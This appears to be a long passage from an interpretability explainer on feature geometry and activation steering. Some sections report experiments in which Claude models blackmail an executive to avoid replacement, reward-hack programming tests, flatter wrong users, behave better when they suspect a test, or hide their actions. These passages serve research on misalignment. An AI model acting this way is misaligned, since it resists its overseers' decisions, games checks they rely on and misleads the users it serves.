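Needing two dimensions doesn't by itself make something a new kind of feature. A place's latitude and longitude also need two, but they are just two ordinary features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test to tell these cases apart. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either

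- statistically independent, roughly like latitude and longitude, or
- never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own axis.

A circle can't be split into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. If the first coordinate of a point on the circle is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them so. If the parts were never active together, many of the points would lie on one straight line, but a line can pass through the points for at most two of the seven days.

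Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores. The first measures how much information each part gives about the other, under the rotation that minimizes this. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one direction. The penalty on coefficients favours dictionary entries that point straight at the activations, so an autoencoder tends to represent a circular feature with many entries around the circle. The researchers grouped entries with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results.

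In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. The test ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups. The researchers had already spotted these circles by eye, so the ranking shows only that the test recognises them. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

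### What models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, they then moved the day's position on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

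*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition when it adds days or months, rather than rotating the circle. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do something similar to rotation.

The model combines the two numbers at the last token of the question in layer 18, but probes don't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations into a plain addition prompt, the model output the sum in over 60% of cases, sometimes with 100 added. This often worked even for questions the model had answered incorrectly. For example, it could correctly compute 10 + 20 = 30 but fail to name the month twenty months after October.

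Only 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation, and the model uses largely the same ones for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving the point on the circle changes which month the model starts from, whether the model then rotates the circle or converts the month to a number.

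### The space between the days

A feature manifold is a curve or surface whose points represent the possible values of a feature. Fitting a circle through seven points, one for each day of the week, doesn't show that the points in between mean anything. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah suggested testing whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay a little closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

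Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The shifts also had almost no effect on the time the model predicted. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long push along a direction that separates early from late times, outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours.

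Uncertain prompts also leave the gaps between the days mostly empty. When a prompt said that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. When the prompt split evenly between the days, the vector was 21–27% shorter than when the day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues also took 16-token extracts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven vectors together. After they subtracted this shared shift, the vectors formed seven separate clusters, so the weekday representation looks more like seven spokes than a continuous ring. Weekdays are discrete, so this doesn't rule out continuous curves for quantities such as age or length.

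### Spirals for numbers and a curve for line length

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties, such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers as a generalised spiral (a helix). They describe the vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors. One has the weight a itself. The other eight form pairs with the weights

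cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T)

where the period T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. The pair with T = 10 places numbers on a circle according to their last digit.

Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. With T = 10, 7 lies at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Adding the two vectors wouldn't work, because their sum points to 270 degrees, halfway between 7 and 8. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, as in cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, so a model needs non-linear layers to do it.

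To test whether the models use the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in an addition problem, then inserted the fitted spiral vector for the original number into the models' activations. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation vector and 6.13 for its nine strongest principal components. The spiral did worse than the principal components on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 compared with 6.65) and on two other tasks, so it probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about numbers. The 28 neurons Feucht and colleagues found also use circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, even for adding months.

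Another curve represents the length of a line of text. In documents with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word no longer fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The average vectors for counts of 1 to 150 characters since the last line break form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can still read the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe does not show that the count lies along a single direction.

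A single direction would be of limited use here. If the vector for a count were the count times v, any dot product that was positive at 40 would be twice as large at 80. On a curve, each count has its own direction, so a dot product can be highest near 40. Orthogonal directions for each count would also allow this, but they would take 150 dimensions. Neighbouring counts on the curve are hard to tell apart, however, and the paper's probes were typically off by about five characters.

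The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the edit was limited to the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions hurt predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. Some attention heads also rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that their dot product is largest when a certain number of characters remain in the line.

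Ten dictionary entries cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement tiling. Alternatively, a small group of entries can together span the whole curve. Either way, a researcher who looks at one entry at a time could miss the curve.

### Rays, and a code without them

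Olah's definition of a linear representation, described earlier, allows features with several dimensions as long as they add and scale. Each point on a feature manifold then has its own ray from the origin, so a change in meaning requires a change in direction. Most linear methods still work because they deal with one ray at a time. But a continuous curve has infinitely many rays, and there is no obvious reason to count only some of them as features.

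Weekdays fit this account well. In GPT-2, they form a cone rather than a circle, because days differ in intensity as well as angle. Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty shortened a day's vector and that context mostly added the same vector to every day. Line length also fits, since the length of its vector reflects the model's confidence in the count.

Numbers are a less clear case of linear representation. Their spiral is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so it satisfies the equation for a linear representation if the weights, such as cos(360° × a/10), count as features. But the part that grows with a represents the number by its length, so without the circles, 40 and 80 would point in the same direction. The patching experiments show that the model uses the spiral, but they don't show that a longer vector represents the same number more strongly.

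Position codes in small recurrent networks don't fit at all. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks represent a token's position by the size of its vector. Suppose "a" is (1, 0), "b" is (0, 1), and each later position is a tenth the size of the one before. The sequence "a b a" then becomes

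(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part is "a", so the network outputs "a" and receives it as its next input. It then subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1), and "b" is now the largest. The vectors still add, but making a vector ten times longer moves its token one position earlier instead of making it more intense. "b in second position" has no ray of its own, and a probe could not read it from any fixed direction.

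To test this account, Csordás and colleagues edited one token in the stored sequence by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled to suit the position. The edit worked in 83% of cases with 48 hidden units and 87% with 64. Edits that assumed separate linear subspaces worked in at most 1%. Networks with 512 or more units did give each position its own subspace, probably because they had room for the 270 directions that thirty tokens in nine positions require. The size-based code needs only 30. It is unclear how far this matters for language models, because the code works only when the network reads tokens back in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers.

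Lee and colleagues also list the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, but it is one only if every feature must be one-dimensional. The position code violates both that requirement and Olah's broader definition.

### A circle from word statistics

Prieto and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the circle of months already exists in the text. In Wikipedia articles, January appears with December and February more often than with August. Principal component analysis of the twelve months' occurrences gives a circle without any neural network.

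The four seasons show why a cyclic feature needs two directions. Suppose each season has a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.3 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. The strongest pattern is all four rising and falling together, with a strength of 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. The contrast between spring and autumn and the contrast between summer and winter each have a strength of 1. The contrast between spring and autumn on one side and summer and winter on the other has a strength of 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. Using the two contrasts of strength 1 as axes puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle.

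A network with too few dimensions keeps the strongest patterns, so it keeps the circle, which it can use because of the constructive interference described earlier. If this explanation is right, the circle should disappear when the network has enough dimensions. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, the month vectors became orthogonal as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement for longer.

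Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a more general version for word embeddings. If the frequency with which two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, these frequencies determine the shape that the months' embeddings form. The shape remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain this with a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and explains why the circle of fifths appears in learned embeddings of musical chords.

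### Presence coding and value coding

Models trained on modular addition form circles even when all pairs of numbers occur equally often, so correlations can't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "March". The position of the "March" feature relative to the "April" feature depends on correlations and available space, and has no function of its own. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Two such features form a map or a circle when plotted against each other because the quantities have that shape.

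As an example of value coding, they trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it hadn't been trained on with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the dimensions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those dimensions.

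Prieto and colleagues suggest deciding between the two accounts by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. This is harder in language, because Karkada and colleagues' result means that the surrounding words matter as well as direct pairs. A match also wouldn't rule out value coding, since later layers could use a circle that arose from correlations. Stronger evidence for value coding would be that intermediate points have intermediate meanings and that the model computes with the coordinates.

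On this evidence, weekdays and months look mainly presence-coded, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. The gaps between weekdays seem empty, and the model converts months to numbers before adding them. The line-length curve looks value-coded, because its neighbouring points represent neighbouring counts and attention heads compare positions on it.

### Arithmetic on a curve

Adding a vector can still move one known value to another. Adding "Thursday" minus "Monday" to Monday gives Thursday exactly. But the same vector doesn't move other days forward by three. Adding it to Tuesday gives about (−1.28, 1.22), which is closest in direction to Thursday, not Friday, and is 1.8 times as long as any day's vector. Moving any day three days forward takes a rotation of about 154 degrees.

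Subtraction has a similar problem. Removing the Tuesday direction from Monday leaves (0.61, −0.49), which points closer to Sunday than to Monday. Removing the day of the week altogether requires removing the whole plane.

The path also matters when a change should be gradual. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where no day is strongly represented. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in Llama 3.1 8B. The most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

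They also measured how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it normally produces. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For people's ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. Both paths start and end at the same points, so the curve's lower totals come from the points in between. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model predicting numbers from a distribution with a changing mean. Steering along a straight line pushed the model's predictions away from the intended distribution.

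Not every point on a smooth path is necessarily meaningful. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activations at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved along the weekday curve at layer 2 instead, the output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. It therefore makes sense to rotate weekdays by whole days. Stopping partway along a curve is useful only for quantities whose intermediate values the model represents.

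## Changing a model's behaviour by adding, removing and swapping directions

If a model uses a direction to represent a concept, editing its activation vectors along that direction should change its output in a way that fits the concept. Researchers make these edits while the model is running, without changing its weights. Four kinds of edit are common, and each supports a different conclusion.

### The four operations

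Let x be the activation vector, let **a** be a feature's representation vector, and let b be the feature's probe vector, scaled so that b · **a** = 1. Let u = **a**/‖**a**‖, which has length 1.

- Addition gives x + αa, where α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the feature.
- Ablation gives x − (u · x)u, which removes everything along the feature direction.
- Setting the feature to a fixed value c, often called clamping, gives x + (c − b · x)a.
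- Exchanging two features s and t, with values zₛ and zₜ, gives x + (zₜ − zₛ)(aₛ − aₜ), so that each feature takes the other's value.

In the cat and happy example, x is (2.6, 0.8), with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1. The edits have these effects:

| Edit | New activation vector | Cat probe | Happy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| Add the happy vector once | (3.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
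| Ablate the happy direction | (1.28, −0.96) | 2 | −1.2 |
| Set happy to 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Exchange cat and happy | (2.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 |

Ablation overshoots because the two features overlap. The dot product of x with the happy direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2.2, of which 1 comes from the happy feature and 1.2 from the cat feature (its value of 2 times the overlap of 0.6). Ablation removes all 2.2, so the happy value becomes 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. If the model then wrote gloomy text, a researcher might conclude that this is how it writes without happiness, when the edit had made the happy value negative rather than zero.

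Removing everything along the happy probe's direction, (0, 1), causes a different error. It gives (2.6, 0), for which the happy probe correctly reads 0 but the cat probe wrongly reads 2.6. Setting the value to 0 avoids both errors, but it requires the representation vector as well as the probe vector. Researchers often have only one estimated vector and use it for both, which makes setting the value to 0 the same as ablation.

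Adding a feature's vector to a model's activations tests whether more of that feature is enough to produce a behaviour. A long enough vector in any direction will disrupt the model, so the test needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length and a check that the output still makes sense. Subtracting the vector is also informative, since it should usually have the opposite effect.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the feature. The behaviour may disappear only because the edit damaged the model in general, so researchers should also remove other directions and test unrelated abilities. If the behaviour remains, the model may still represent the concept somewhere else.

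Clamping a feature to a high value is another test of whether it is enough to cause a behaviour. Researchers can also hold a feature at its original value while they make a different edit to the model. If that edit no longer changes the behaviour, it must have acted through the feature.

Swapping one concept's direction for another tests a more specific prediction than adding or removing a direction, because the output should change to fit the new concept. The new concept should be one whose answer the model was unlikely to give anyway. Researchers must also check that the new concept's vector doesn't itself contain part of the answer.

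### Early steering experiments

Turner and others introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations while the model writes. A single pair of prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition, by Rimsky and others, averages the difference over many pairs of contrasting examples, so the resulting direction is a difference of means.

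In 2024, Templeton and others at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Other researchers found that whether chat models refuse harmful requests depends heavily on one direction. By April 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) listed more than 200 papers on locating and editing the internal parts of language models.

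### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether directions for emotions affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the word or direct synonyms.

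They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which cancels anything the stories have in common, such as being fiction. To reduce other confounds, they ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions along which its activations varied, taking enough directions to cover half of the variance. They removed these directions from the emotion vectors, although the main findings also held without this step.

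The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 mg and the text was otherwise identical. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

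In the first steering test, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. The researchers used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

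The researchers then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity that previously had an even chance of being chosen over another would be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, how strongly a vector's activity had originally correlated with the scores, positively or negatively, predicted how much steering with it raised or lowered them (r = 0.85). Because the vectors were added at the activity descriptions, steering may have worked partly by changing how the model interpreted the activities.

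The next test made the model an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails it reads reveal that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the test so often that it never attempted blackmail. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length, so a strength of 0.05 means a steering vector 5% as long.

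A third experiment gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python allows. It could cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and using a formula that fails on other lists. Exploiting a test like this is called reward hacking.

| Steering | Blackmail in the replacement scenario | Reward hacking on the list task |
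|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" (0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" (0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" (0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" (0.05) | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, subtracting the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.1 gave a reward hacking rate of about 5%, while adding it gave about 70%. Subtracting "calm" gave a rate of about 65%, and adding it gave about 10%.

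Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend only on whether the mood is good or bad, and it is unlikely that simply disturbing the model by this amount raises the rate. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength, when the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's written reasoning contained fewer moral reservations.

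Adding the directions for "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, while subtracting them made it harsher. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested that this was coincidence, but with "loving" added it called the ability a gift.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these results "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

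### Do the vectors represent emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the emotion vectors may be stand-ins for features the model represents about its situation, such as how few options remain or how likely it is that someone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so averaging activations over emotional stories would produce a vector that partly overlaps with these features. Adding the "desperate" vector would then also signal to later layers that few options remain, and that could be what increases reward hacking.

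Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and those for negative emotions reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait, had the same effect as one for paranoia. Peiris argues that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. In another case, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model tried to prove something unprovable, and less active once it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active, although the proof was wrong.

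The false proof is weak evidence for either side, since a person who wrongly believed a proof was correct would also feel satisfied. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the reward hacking, the steered text should have looked desperate, and it didn't. But in the blackmail test, adding the same vector did make the model's written reasoning frantic. Peiris then says that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the outcome, which is the reverse of what happened on the programming tasks.

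The general objection still applies, because both explanations predict that adding the vectors will change behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues say that some confounds from the stories probably remain and that emotion vectors are certainly not the only cause of these behaviours. The experiments show that the directions affect behaviour, but they don't establish whether "desperate" is the right name for what the model represents.

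Peiris suggests checking whether emotion vectors were active in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic's report describes sparse autoencoder entries for concealment and avoiding suspicion that were active in these episodes, but gives no results for emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were inactive, a safety monitor that tracked only those vectors would miss this kind of behaviour. Another test is whether entries related to reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they do, desperation is less likely to be the cause of the reward hacking.

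### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

Swapping two concepts tests their role more precisely than adding an emotion does, because each swap should produce a particular answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) swapped concepts using Jacobian lens vectors, which measure how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce each token. For each swap, the researchers found the combination of the two concepts' vectors that best fits the activation, swapped the two coefficients, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This corrects for overlap between the two vectors but not for overlap with other features.

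In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model would have answered "soccer", replacing the "soccer" vector with the "rugby" vector changed its answer to "rugby". Across 14 categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, although it had been outside the top ten before the swap.

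The researchers repeated the test with concept vectors computed as a difference of means. They split each vector into a small part that lens vectors can capture and a much larger remainder, and scaled the two edits to the same size. Swapping along the small part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they swapped along the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to zero, so the remainder's small effect had passed through those coordinates.

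Swaps can also change a step that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated concept made the answer that fits the new concept the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

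Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the animal swap worked because the "spider" vector already contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same method changed a rhyme the model had planned. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended the next line with "coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

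If several parts of a model read the same representation, one swap should change the answers to several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

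Results were less clear-cut in the wider test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along other directions.

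Some tasks don't depend on these vectors even though they use the same information. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passages in Spanish, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

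Similarly, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the line length that the model reported from 46 to 65, but not where it broke lines. Line breaks depend on the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found, which a separate set of edits did affect. So a failed intervention may mean only that the task uses a different representation of the same information.

### Suppressing concepts

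The researchers also removed many lens vectors at once. At each token, they found the ten most active vectors, kept any for words the model was about to produce, and removed the rest across a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. The edited Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than an unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and completing analogies.

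Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment analysis and finding answers in a text, so the edit hadn't damaged the model in general. Performance on maths problems dropped less when the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that the ablated vectors hold intermediate results, since written working can hold them too.

A more targeted ablation used a version of the blackmail scenario. Before the final version of Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". To find out whether the model was avoiding blackmail because it suspected a test, the researchers removed the lens vectors of 28 such tokens. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13.

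Suspicion of a test therefore explains some of the model's good behaviour in this scenario, but the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of the runs, and it often gave ethical reasons for declining. The ablation may also have removed more than suspicion, because words such as "fake" and "experiment" have other uses.

Removing Sonnet 4.5's most active lens vectors while it narrated its stream of consciousness made its language flat and mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size made little difference. Removing them had the same effect when the model described an imagined person's experience. The vectors seem to support writing about experience in general, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model has experiences of its own.

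The researchers also used ablation to investigate why a training method worked. They trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" became more prominent in the lens. Ablating the new concepts undid most of the improvement, which suggests that they helped cause it.

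### Persona vectors

Character traits can be steered in much the same way as emotions. In 2025, Chen and others published an automated method for finding persona vectors, the directions that correspond to traits. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes forty questions and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations under each kind. The other half are for testing. The main example traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

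Chen and others also used the vectors during training. When fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic, for example, its activations shifted along the sycophancy vector, so the shift could serve as a warning. To prevent this, they added the unwanted trait's vector throughout fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training makes the model less likely to build that trait into its weights. Suppose the training data favour a sycophancy value of 2 and the model's own value is 0. If the researchers add 2 during training, the model already fits this aspect of the data, so its weights don't need to change. When they remove the vector after training, the value returns to 0. In their tests, this method limited the unwanted traits and did less harm to general ability than subtracting the vector from a model that had already acquired the trait.

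In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to both ends of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology. A language model scored each trait's strength in the answers from 0 to 100. Adding the "nervous" vector once raised that trait's score from 13 to 46, and adding it twice raised the score to 97. Adding the "self-interested" vector twice raised its score only from 8 to 21, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. "Dependable" started at 94, so it had little room to rise.

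They also tested arithmetic with pairs of traits. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness scores. Adding "outgoing" and subtracting "compassionate" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but opposite traits had strongly negative cosine similarities and "nervous" overlapped with "careless". The results are therefore better evidence that traits can be added and subtracted than that they are independent.

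### Adding several vectors at once

Overlap between two vectors affects how well they combine. Suppose two trait vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity s, and a combined vector produces a trait if its dot product with that trait's vector is at least 1. Adding λ times the second vector to the first gives a dot product of 1 + λs with the first and s + λ with the second. If s = 0.5, then λ = 0.5 gives dot products of 1.25 and 1, so both traits appear. If s = −0.5, the second trait needs λ = 1.5, which reduces the dot product with the first vector to 0.25.

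*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally, under its own assumptions, that no choice of λ produces both traits if the similarity is negative. However, the proof fixes the strength of the first vector. In the simplified example, adding each vector twice gives readings of 1 and 1, but it changes the activations more.

Even when four vectors of equal length are orthogonal, their sum is twice as long as each one, which may push the activations far outside their normal range. Averaging the four avoids this but leaves each at a quarter of its strength.

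Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found a trade-off of this kind in practice. They made 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or emojis, and applied up to four at once in two open models. They tried making the vectors orthogonal before adding them, applying each at a different layer, and using two kinds of averaging. With every method, the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew, and settings that strengthened the traits made the text less coherent.

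A fixed strength also ignores what the model is already doing. If a model is already writing in German, for instance, it doesn't need another push towards German. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, therefore let the strength of each vector depend on the current activation vector x:

α = w · x + k

They kept the steering vectors fixed and trained only w and k, which together act as a gate. They had nine models combine one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, such as writing formally or humorously. The score was a harmonic mean, which is low if any part fails. For example, scores of 90 for language and 10 for humour give 18.

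| Method | Average score for language and behaviour together |
|---|---|
| Vectors at constant strength | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Separately trained gates did worse than prompting the model, because each gate was trained on activations that the other vector hadn't changed. Training the gates together fixed this, and even with three attributes the method scored at least 80 on every model.

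Combining constant-strength vectors also damaged the models' general knowledge. On standard tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at constant strength and 41.6% with two. With two jointly trained gates, they averaged 63.9%.

The gates had one advantage in this comparison, because they learned from example texts that showed both attributes together, while the constant vectors came from separate data. But both methods used the same directions, so much of the trouble with constant addition must come from the strengths at which they were added. Gates are less convenient than simple vector arithmetic, because each new combination of attributes needs its own examples and training.

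## Why steering works unevenly and what it can prove

The same steering vector often helps on some prompts, does nothing on others and has the opposite of the intended effect on the rest, but averaging the results hides this variation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of two-option questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and preferring a small reward now to a large one later. They computed each vector as a difference of means and added it to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

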